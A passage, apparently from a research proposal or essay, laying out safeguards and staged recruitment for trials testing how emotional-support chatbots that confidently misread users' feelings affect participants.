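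Participants should also report two or three weeks later what they did about the problem and how they are doing. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) describes a large trial in which up to 79% of people followed a chatbot's advice after one 20-minute session, with no measurable gain in well-being two to three weeks later. If the trial had ended with the chat, it would have recorded the chatbot's influence but missed the lack of benefit.

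The first trial should recruit adults who are not in crisis and ask them to write about everyday troubles. Lubrano and colleagues told their participants that the chatbot was not a therapy tool, let them switch topics and reminded them that they could withdraw. A trial of confident misreadings needs more than that:

- Researchers screen participants beforehand, and a clinician is on call during every session.
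- Any sign of danger takes the participant out of the experiment and brings the same response whichever group they were in.
- An independent board watches the results and can stop the confident version early.
- At the end, participants learn which version they received and see their own private record again, so that nobody leaves with the model's word for a feeling they had described differently.

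Simulated users can help rule out dangerous designs before anyone is exposed to them. Yan and colleagues used simulation to test a chatbot instructed not to refer users to professional help, because they could not have paired it with a distressed person. But their results depended heavily on which model played the user. Describing the user as anxious about being abandoned raised the share of messages that treated the chatbot as having a mind by 24 percentage points with one model and by less than 2 with another.

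Permanently excluding vulnerable people would mean never testing the wording on those it might harm most. A second trial could recruit people in stable treatment for depression, with their clinicians' involvement. It should start with the hedged and questioning versions, and add the confident one only if misread participants in the first trial came to no harm.
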